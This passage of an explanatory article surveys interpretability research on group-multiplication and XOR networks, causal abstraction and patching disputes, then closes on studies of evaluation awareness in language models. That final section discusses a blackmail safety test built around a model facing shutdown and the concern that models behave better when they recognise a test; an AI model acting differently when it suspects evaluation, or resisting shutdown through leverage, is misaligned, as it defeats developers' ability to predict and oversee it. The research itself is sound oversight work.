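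The ReLU loses some of this information. Each cell covers 4 of the 36 pairs, so the neuron fires on 12 pairs and outputs 0 on the other 24, but only half of those 24 have a product that sends object 1 to place 3. For example, the sum for 132 × 123 is −1, so the neuron outputs 0 even though the product leaves object 1 in place 1. A second neuron with both signs reversed fires in the three cells below the diagonal. The two outputs add up to |*L* + *R*|, which is 0 only on the diagonal.

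When either neuron fires, it lowers the scores of 312 and 321. There are nine questions of this kind, one for each pairing of an object with a place. The right answer is never penalised, but every wrong answer puts at least two objects in the wrong place and is penalised for them. Stander and colleagues describe the same arrangement for S₅, with 25 questions. The values in their worked example are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

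### Evidence that fits both accounts

Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication would look the same if the network tracked cosets. In the matrix multiplication explanation, the score for *z* comes from a trace, which equals the number of objects that *z* and the product send to the same place. Each coset here is the set of permutations that send one particular object to one particular place, so the trace is also the number of cosets that contain both *z* and the product. A network that adds up coset memberships will therefore produce scores that follow the traces.

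Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, apart from the products of 1 and −1 in the sign representation. This is compatible with the recovery of the matrices by Chughtai's team. A product's permutation matrix has a 1 in row 3, column 1 if the product sends object 1 to place 3, and a 0 otherwise. The hand-worked neuron's average output over the six pairs *x*, *y* with a given product is 0 if that product sends object 1 to place 3, and 2/3 if it doesn't. Anyone who extracts the part of the hidden layer that depends only on the product will therefore find the entries of its matrix, even though the neuron has only added two numbers and applied a ReLU. Removing that part would ruin the network's answers under either account.

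| Observation | Multiplying matrices | Tracking cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the traces | Expected | Expected |
| The hidden layer contains the product's matrix, and removing it ruins accuracy | Expected | Expected |
| Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation | Expected | Partly explained |
| Each neuron's inputs are constant on cosets | Not expected | Expected |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights | Not expected | Expected |

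The last two rows are evidence against the matrix account, or at least show that it is incomplete. The output weights of neurons that tracked the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average was about zero for neurons that tracked cosets of different but closely related subgroups, even though such neurons often use the same irreducible representation. Grouping the neurons by representation would hide this difference.

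The third row is a problem for the coset account. The hand-worked neuron would behave identically with place values 2, 1 and 0, because only their differences affect the sum. Its inputs would still be constant on cosets. But those values don't add up to zero, so they include a component from the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to everything. The trained networks didn't learn such mixtures, and Stander and colleagues say they can't explain why.

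### Interventions that also work without cosets

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by changing the networks in ways whose effects it predicts. If the signs of *L* and *R* are both reversed, the network should still work, because sums of 0 remain 0, but reversing only one sign should ruin it. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because one neuron then does the work of two. Adding positive noise to the sums should hurt more than adding negative noise, because it makes neurons fire when they should be silent. The results matched all these predictions.

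A year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried the same changes on networks that add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one that contains only 0, so the networks can't be using the coset method. Yip and colleagues had already found that networks for modular addition use a different method, based on cosines. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

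| Change | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for *x* and *y* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. Stander's team had considered the absolute-value result especially strong evidence, because the loss fell and the matrix account gave no reason to expect that. But it fell in the modulo-53 networks too. Wu and colleagues explain this with the identity

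ReLU(*s*) = (*s* + |*s*|)/2

In the circuit they describe for S₅, the *s*/2 terms cancel when all the neurons are summed, so only the |*s*|/2 terms affect the answer. Switching to |*s*| doubles those terms.

The interventions were external checks on the coset account, which would have been refuted if accuracy had collapsed when both signs were reversed. Passing them was weaker evidence than it appeared, because nobody had checked whether a network using a different method would also pass.

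### Triangles, cosets and matrices together

Wu and colleagues found structure in the S₅ networks that both earlier teams had missed. In the triangle example, the corners *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are vectors of length 1 from the centre. The 2×2 matrix *ρ*(*x*) moves the triangle onto itself, so it permutes the corners. A set of vectors that the matrices of *ρ* permute is called a *ρ*-set. The standard representation of S₅ has a *ρ*-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

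According to their account, each neuron corresponds to two members of the set, *b* and *b*′, and has

*L*(*x*) = *b*·*ρ*(*x*)*a*, *R*(*y*) = −*a*·*ρ*(*y*)*b*′, *u*(*z*) = −*b*·*ρ*(*z*)*b*′

where the vector *a* is the same for all the neurons in the circuit. With *b* = *b*₃ and *b*′ = *b*₁, this is the neuron worked by hand. The value of each place is the length of its corner's shadow along *a*, and a suitable *a* gives 1, 0 and −1. The output weight is −1 for the permutations that send object 1 to place 3, and ½ for the others.

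S₃ needs nine of these neurons, one for each ordered choice of two corners, with repeats allowed. For any pair *x*, *y*, the three neurons that would lower the right answer's score output zero. The outputs of all nine add up to a score of 2 for the right answer, 0.5 for two wrong answers and −1 for the other three. These scores are the same for all 36 pairs because the score of a candidate answer *z* depends only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when *z* = *xy*. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance.

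The new account keeps the correct part of each older one. Wu's team proved that a neuron's inputs have this form exactly when they are constant on cosets and use a single irreducible representation. All the networks they examined had both properties. But neither older account explains how the neurons fit together. The coset account allows place values of 1, 0.99 and −1, although a network with those values would barely distinguish places 1 and 2. According to the matrix account, the ReLUs multiply matrices, but it doesn't explain how they do so.

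The combined account also explains a result that had surprised Chughtai's team. S₅ has another irreducible representation with 4×4 matrices, the sign-standard representation, and networks learned it much less often than the standard one. The smallest *ρ*-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the sign-standard, so a complete circuit takes at least 25 neurons for the standard and 100 for the sign-standard. Ranking all the representations of S₅ by the size of their smallest *ρ*-set, from small to large, also ranks them from most to least often learned. Wu's team already knew these frequencies, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

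### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A good explanation should make it possible to prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and does four things:

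1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the idealised network's score for the right answer is certain to beat every other score.
3. It calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs *x*, *y* for which the lead is too large for the difference to overturn.

The real network's accuracy is at least the share of pairs that pass. In the S₃ example, the right answer leads by 1.5 in the idealised network for every pair. If no real score differs from its ideal value by more than 0.7, the right answer scores at least 1.3 and the best wrong answer at most 1.2, so the network must be correct. If the differences could be as large as 0.8, the right answer might score 1.2 and a wrong one 1.3. The network may still be correct on every pair, but the verifier can't guarantee that it is correct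 on any of them.

This is why a wrong or incomplete explanation gives a weak bound. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network is unlike the real one, so the possible difference between them is large. If it's incomplete, the verifier has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves open. The verifier can't overstate the accuracy, because it checks the explanation against the weights.

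A good explanation also saves computation. For a network with *m* neurons and a group of |*G*| elements, trying every pair takes a number of steps proportional to *m*|*G*|³. With the combined account, step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network, because the lead is the same for every pair, and the whole proof takes about *m*|*G*|² steps. On S₅, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to find the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

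The results below are for 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Explanation given to the verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (try every pair) | 100% |
| Multiplying matrices | No useful bound |
| Tracking cosets | 0% |
| Combined account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Combined account, the 55 networks it fits | 91.7% |

Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for the matrix account, saying only that they couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation. The matrix account doesn't explain the ReLU step, so it gives a verifier little to work with. The coset verifier found a margin in favour of the right answer, but the possible difference between the idealised and real networks was always larger than that margin.

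With the combined account, the bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The account fits 55 networks, and the bound was at least 95% for 45 of them. The 45 networks that the account doesn't fit contributed almost nothing to the average. Wu's team found that in these networks, either *a* varied between neurons or the circuit lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Their outputs were still correct, so these networks must combine their neurons in some other way that nobody has fully explained. Checking the neurons one at a time would not have revealed this.

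A bound of 0% doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because the bound also depends on how the informal explanation is turned into a verifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been stricter than necessary. The coset account doesn't cover the constants that the networks add to the scores, so they trained networks without them for this test, but the bound was still 0%. They regard proofs and interventions as complementary, because a tight bound strongly supports an explanation and a failed intervention counts strongly against one.

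### Proofs for larger networks

The combined account does less well on groups other than S₅. By the same criteria, it failed to fit 48% of networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of 60 permutations in S₅ that can be made with an even number of swaps. The proofs also gave no meaningful bound on the S₅ networks' loss, which depends on the confidence of their outputs as well as their accuracy.

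Large models are harder to verify. The verifier needs a definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for multiplying permutations but not for most of what a language model does. It also has to assume that small errors add up in the worst possible way. If each of 128 neurons could shift a score by 0.01, the verifier must allow for a total shift of 1.28. That would be enough to overturn the lead of 1.5 in the S₃ example if the right answer's score fell while another rose. If the errors had random signs, the total would typically be about 0.11. In a network with many layers, the errors of one layer also pass into the next.

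*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies this build-up of patternless errors as a key obstacle, even though it studied only one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. It suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case. The method might then work on larger models, but the result would no longer be a proof, and an estimate could be too high.

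Later work has argued for the method more than it has extended its use. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for judging any explanation of a network's mechanism, because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, and cites three studies that use it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) instead analyzes training mathematically, to find out whether networks that learn to multiply in an arbitrary finite group learn its irreducible representations. A proof that they do would help explain why these representations keep appearing in the weights, but it wouldn't support one of the three accounts over the others, since the representations are there according to all three.

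Even a tight bound shows only that the real network is close enough to the idealised one to give the same answers. A different idealised network might be just as close and just as quick to check. This is a real possibility even for very small networks, since many different explanations of XOR networks pass the same causal tests.

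## XOR networks: many explanations that pass the same causal tests

An XOR network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Because there are only four possible input combinations, researchers can test every candidate explanation of a small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and found tens of thousands of explanations of a single network that met the field's usual standards. They ask whether explanations are "identifiable", a term from statistics that here means only one explanation can meet the standards.

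### One hidden unit, two readings

The following network computes XOR with three hidden units.

*n* = ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*b* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*s* = ReLU(*n* + *b*)

output = 1 − *s*

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | *n* | *b* | *s* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit *n* fires when neither input is 1, and *b* fires when both are. We could say that *s* fires when at least one of *n* and *b* does, or when exactly one does. These readings differ only when *n* and *b* fire together, which no input can cause, so every activation in the table fits both. The second reading isn't much use because it explains one XOR by another, but that doesn't make it false.

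### Swapping activations between two runs

An interchange intervention, which Huang and colleagues used to swap years in GPT-2, can produce the missing case. It copies an activation from one run of the network, called the source, into another, called the base. Making the same swap in the proposed algorithm gives a prediction to compare with the network's answer.

Suppose the source is (0, 0), the base is (1, 1), and we swap *n*. The source run gives *n* = 1 and the base run gives *b* = 1, so *s* = 2 and the output is −1. If we count outputs above ½ as "true", this one is "false". The "at least one" reading predicts that result, but the "exactly one" reading predicts *s* = 0 and an output of "true".

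Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs.

| Unit swapped | "At least one" | "Exactly one" |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| *n* | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| *b* | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Swapping only *s* would give both readings a perfect score. In larger networks, researchers can't try every pair, so they estimate the accuracy from a random sample. With ten random pairs, the "exactly one" reading would still get a perfect score on *n* about 52% of the time.

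These tests belong to a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. Here the map translates any activation above ½ as "true", and only the "at least one" reading passes.

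A defender of the other reading could still object that the pair that refuted it set *s* to 2, a value *s* never has when the network runs normally. One could object to very strong steering for the same reason.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it for mechanisms in the two ways researchers usually do.

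The first way to find an explanation starts with a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone. The researchers tested every possible part by deleting the rest of the network, and kept those that made no errors. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed the logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each unit's activations. The second way starts with an algorithm. They took a formula for XOR, tried assigning its intermediate steps to every group of units, and kept the assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

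| What they counted | Standard | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No errors on XOR | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | Every gate matches its unit's activations | 45,543 |
| Assignments of two candidate algorithms to units | Interchange intervention accuracy of 1 | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect assignments. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Among networks with any valid explanation, none had exactly one reading from the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment from the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

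The explanations disagree less than these counts suggest. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, which fall into six groups of four. The four readings in a group use the same threshold between "true" and "false" for each unit, so they give every unit the same value on every input. They differ only about combinations that never occur, as the two readings of *s* do. For example, one unit can be read as "the first or the second" of the two units that feed it, or as "the first", because the second is never true without the first. Swapping single units might distinguish some of these readings, but the circuit-first search didn't require them to pass any intervention.

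The differences between groups are larger. One first-layer unit means "not both inputs" in three of the groups and "neither input" in the other three. This is possible if the unit has three levels of activation, say 2 when neither input is 1, 1 when exactly one is, and 0 when both are. A threshold of ½ then gives "not both", and a threshold of 1½ gives "neither".

On the same network, the interchange test was fairly selective. It rejected 52 of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried. The remaining four all work from whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, and none of them uses the other textbook method, "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". Two of the four are:

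- not (*A* and *B*), and (*A* or *B*)
- not [(*A* and *B*) or not (*A* or *B*)]

Swapping the names "true" and "false" for the intermediate units turns one formula into the other, so the two differ only in notation, like a length given in metres or feet. Renaming can't settle the disagreement about location, because in both formulas the step that checks whether at least one input is 1 could be assigned to either of two different first-layer units with a perfect score.

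Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search it exhaustively, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

In the XOR study, each step of an algorithm had to be located in particular units. Researchers usually allow more freedom, because networks often spread information over many units. In distributed alignment search, a learned map *φ* converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, and each variable of the algorithm is assigned its own subset of them. The researcher swaps these coordinates, rather than units, between runs, then uses *φ*⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations. The map is normally linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation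 Dilemma*, investigated what happens if *φ* can be any reversible map.

In the network above, a suitable choice of *φ* can make the refuted "exactly one" reading pass. Let *φ* exchange the activation pairs (*n*, *b*) = (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.2), and leave every other pair alone. Neither pair occurs in a normal run, so the network's ordinary behaviour is unaffected. The swap that refuted the reading now produces the coordinates (1, 1), which *φ*⁻¹ turns into the activations (0.2, 0.2). That makes *s* 0.4 and the output 0.6, which counts as "true", as the "exactly one" reading predicts. The reading now agrees with the network on all 16 pairs for every unit, although the network hasn't changed.

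No linear map can do this. In the original runs on (0, 0) and (1, 1), *n* + *b* is 1 each time. If we swap the "neither" coordinate between these runs, the two patched values of *n* + *b* must still add up to 2, because a linear map preserves sums. The "exactly one" reading requires both values to be below ½, which is impossible.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the trick works generally. Any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, for swaps between actual runs, if five assumptions hold:

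- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Because every input produces distinct activations, *φ* can in effect identify the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in a coordinate. After a swap, *φ*⁻¹ can choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm specifies. The map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable and be able to produce each output. The assumptions are mild for language models, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

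The proof shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so the researchers trained some maps. Their first task used four vectors and asked whether "the first equals the second" has the same truth value as "the third equals the fourth". They trained a small network to over 99% accuracy and tested the algorithm that works out the two equalities and then compares them. With a linear map, the algorithm's interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer represents the two equalities separately by then. When *φ* was a reversible neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so there was no longer a drop to support that conclusion. On networks with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

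The exception was an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes everything else in a single step. It scored about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to their map being too small, since the vector seemed recoverable from the activations.

They then tried Munigety's task of naming which of two people receives an object. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even at the start, when the weights were random. The model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover a model that can't do the task, so this result goes beyond it. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

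Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma. A linear map may miss information that the network stores in another form, but a powerful enough map will find any algorithm in any network, and they know of no principled way to choose a map between these extremes. The same problem arose with probes such as the non-linear colour probe for Othello-GPT, which could compute the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues say the Pythia results incline them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify this formally.

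### Does a patch reveal a pathway or create one?

Linear maps have a problem of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping a single direction can change a model's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Patching a base activation *h* with a source activation *h*′ along a direction *v* of length 1 gives

*h* + [(*h*′ − *h*)·*v*] *v*

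Their example is a network that copies a number. An input *x* produces the hidden activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is the third activation plus twice the second, which equals *x*. The first unit is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but its activation is always 0. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
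|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first two units together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches make the network behave exactly as if its input had been 5, and the same would be true for any two numbers. But in a normal run, the signal passes only through the third unit. The other patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit and writes half of it into the dormant second unit, whose weight of 2 restores the full difference.

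Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the recipient task. Earlier work had traced the signal that encodes which name comes first, and one MLP layer seemed to play almost no part in carrying it. They used distributed alignment search to look for one direction in that layer and another in the residual stream, which does carry the signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model preferred the wrong one.

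| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction of the MLP layer had a large effect, but copying the entire layer, including that direction, had none of the intended effect. Removing the part of the direction that later computation ignores also eliminated most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

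The team that developed distributed alignment search disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024; not the Wu who studied group multiplication) applied the same check to the third unit of the toy network. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so this unit also loses most of its effect, even though it undoubtedly carries the signal. The check would therefore reject a correct explanation.

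That calculation depends on a choice of scale. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but this result weakens it. Even with rescaling, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the disputed direction also gives 5 when its connected part is rescaled.

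Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates would make the disputed direction take the role of the third unit. But they argue that in GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

The two sides also read the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failed search, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right and their own studies often reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues would rather measure how far the direction shifts the model's preference between answers, because several components usually contribute to one signal, and three components that each shifted the preference as much as this direction does would together change the answer.

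The first row of the table is probably the most informative. If the direction normally carried the order of the names, copying the whole layer should have transferred it too, unless another direction in the layer always cancels it out. Makelov and colleagues accept that such cancellation is possible but doubt that it happens in layer after layer. This favours their account of how GPT-2 normally does the task. But Wu and colleagues are right that a patch's effect is a fact about the network, and that a genuine direction can overlap with a disconnected one. The groups have since moved closer. The conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) adds Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply, as an author.

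### What the proposed remedies rule out

Requiring the map to be linear ruled out the "exactly one" reading of *s*, and on Pythia it kept the untrained models from scoring well. But it doesn't rule out the disputed direction in GPT-2, which is linear, or the assignments in the XOR study, which used whole units and were even more restricted. The requirement can also exclude correct descriptions, because some information isn't stored linearly. For example, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

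Researchers can identify maps that have memorised their training data by testing them on held-out interventions. The Pythia maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested them on different names. This test is easy to run, and it would have shown that their eight-layer map was a poor explanation. It can't help when two explanations work for every input, as with the two patches in the copying network. XOR has no further inputs to hold out, but a researcher can still hold out a kind of intervention. For example, a researcher who chose between readings of *s* by swapping only *s* could then test that choice by swapping *n*.

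A random-network control repeats the whole search on an untrained model, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. If the eight-layer map scores nearly 100% on a random Pythia model, the same score on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. But the control can't show which of two explanations is right if both score above the baseline. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

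Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Ranking explanations by simplicity also depends on what counts as a step. If each "and", "or" and "not" is a step, the first of the two XOR formulas above has four steps and the second has five. If "not both" and "neither" are single steps, as they are for someone who builds circuits from NAND and NOR gates, each formula has three.

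The last remedy is to change the claim instead of the test. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Its example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

| Level | Question about refusal | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | Refusal can be read from this layer |
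| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here has this effect under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this run |

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. A successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that it is necessary or that it is the only component that would work. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well, instead of presenting one of them as the mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. They classified the claims largely by verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that these verbs may only reflect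 how people in the field usually write.

By this standard, someone who had swapped only *s* should report that *s* fires either when at least one of *n* and *b* does or when exactly one does, and that these swaps can't distinguish the two possibilities. The report would be accurate, but it couldn't be used to predict what happens when *n* and *b* are both made to fire.

### When several explanations are harmless

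Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues think this view also settles the patching dispute. Wu's team wants explanations that predict and control what a model does, and a patch through a dormant pathway can provide one. Makelov's team wants to know how the model works when nobody intervenes.

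The view is clearly right about the two XOR formulas that differ only in which value is labelled "true", because no experiment could make their predictions differ. It is less convincing for explanations that have only passed the same tests so far. The two readings of *s* predict the same output for every input, so either is good enough for someone who only runs the network, but someone who plans to edit it by switching *n* on needs the right one.

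Joshi and colleagues make a similar objection to judging interpretability by performance on practical test tasks. Success on a test task justifies confidence elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. Two accounts of why a model refuses harmful requests might both let developers raise and lower its refusal rate on every prompt they have tried. If the accounts predict different responses to a new kind of jailbreak, the developers need to know which is right before someone tries the jailbreak.

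## Evaluation awareness: belief about being tested, or recognition of test-like text

Developers test a language model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. The prediction fails if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Researchers have also found internal signals that are stronger during evaluations, even when the model doesn't write about any such suspicion.

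One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after it learns that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

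Such a signal might represent the model's belief that it is being tested. It might instead respond to text that looks artificial or resembles a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. It could also reflect a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, such as a careful refusal, which safety tests call for more often than ordinary use does.

### Three ways to move the signal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe what Opus 4.6 believed, so they varied conditions that should affect the belief and looked at how the autoencoder's explanations changed. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader judge whether the explanation of each token showed awareness of an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged at least one explanation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97%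 agreement with the grader.

| What they changed | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the transcript | 16 evaluations with real use | More than 5% of transcripts aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, against 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts |
| Steering | Six evaluations, steered towards and away from awareness | Rate rose and fell as predicted on all six |
| Realism of the prompts | 11 evaluations before and after rewriting | Rate the same or lower on all 11, with several differences within the noise |

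On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never verbalised any awareness. The team also re-examined nine alignment evaluations in which it had steered the model away from awareness. In six, the model showed almost no awareness before steering. In the other three, both the autoencoder's measure and verbalised awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

The two coding transcripts are the measure's known false positives, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. They are errors only if the signal means "I am being tested" rather than "this text is about tests". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% false-positive rate as an approximate noise floor. But with so few transcripts, two hits are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence of anything.

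Even with 97% agreement, the grader could also mark many transcripts wrongly, because one wrongly flagged explanation out of 50 is enough to mark a transcript as aware. If it wrongly flagged 3% of explanations at random, it would mark 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of transcripts as aware. Its errors on the coding transcripts must have been far rarer. They may be more common on exam questions, since the researchers found it hard to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe the format of a task.

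The blackmail evaluation was the only one where the model often verbalised its suspicion that it was being tested, yet the autoencoder's measure was lower than the verbalised rate. One reason is that a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short remark. But even the explanations for tokens next to the remark didn't mention a test. If the model had held this belief throughout the response, some of those explanations should have reflected it, unless the autoencoder failed to pick it up.

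Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their measure rises and falls with the model's belief. They recommend it only for comparing evaluations or conditions, and they don't claim that a rate of 20% means the model is 20% sure.

### The format objection

Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that responds to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way under all three manipulations. Evaluations contain more benchmark formatting than real use does, and making a prompt realistic removes it. In one edit, Claude turned a chemistry question with four lettered options into a message from someone who had just run the measurement in their own lab and wanted to know which compound they had made. The edit removed the options and also gave a reason to think the request was real, so a lower signal afterwards fits either description.

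The steering evidence is open to the same objection. The researchers pushed the activations along a direction obtained by contrasting a prompt about being tested with a matched prompt. That direction may represent a belief about being tested, or only the topic of testing. If the verbalizer read activations that still contained the added direction, it may just have described the researchers' intervention.

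Some of the explanations counted as awareness are about format. One, from a set of programming tasks called SWE-bench, was "Consistent with swebench task format", and another, from a multilingual knowledge test, was "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions". A model that can name the benchmark could easily infer that it is being tested, but neither explanation includes that inference.

The blackmail scenario has no lettered options, yet one of its explanations read "this is a safety evaluation context". Only a much broader detector, one that responds to contrived plots, could account for that, so the signal may need different descriptions on different evaluations. A tendency to answer carefully also fits the blackmail scenario, but it doesn't explain why the signal appeared on chemistry and general knowledge questions that call for no particular caution.

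### Crossing the situation with the wording

To tell the two descriptions apart, a researcher has to vary the situation and the wording independently. Suppose the question is always which compound a chemist has made.

- **Real, natural wording:** the chemist describes her measurements in a chatty message and says she is about to label the bottle.
- **Real, benchmark-like wording:** she pastes the question with four lettered options from a worksheet, and says she is about to label the bottle.
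- **Staged, natural wording:** the message is chatty, but mentions in passing that there is no bottle and that a program will score the reply.
- **Staged, benchmark-like wording:** the question has lettered options and a note that a program will score the reply.

| Situation and wording | Belief about being tested | Recognition of benchmark-like text | Leaning towards a careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
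| Real, natural | Weak signal | Weak | Same in all four |
| Real, benchmark-like | Weak | Strong | Same in all four |
| Staged, natural | Strong | Weak | Same in all four |
| Staged, benchmark-like | Strong | Strong | Same in all four |

The predictions for belief and format recognition differ only in the two middle rows. To test whether the signal reflects a leaning towards careful answers, the researcher would repeat all four versions with a question about something dangerous. If it does, the signal should rise by about the same amount in each.

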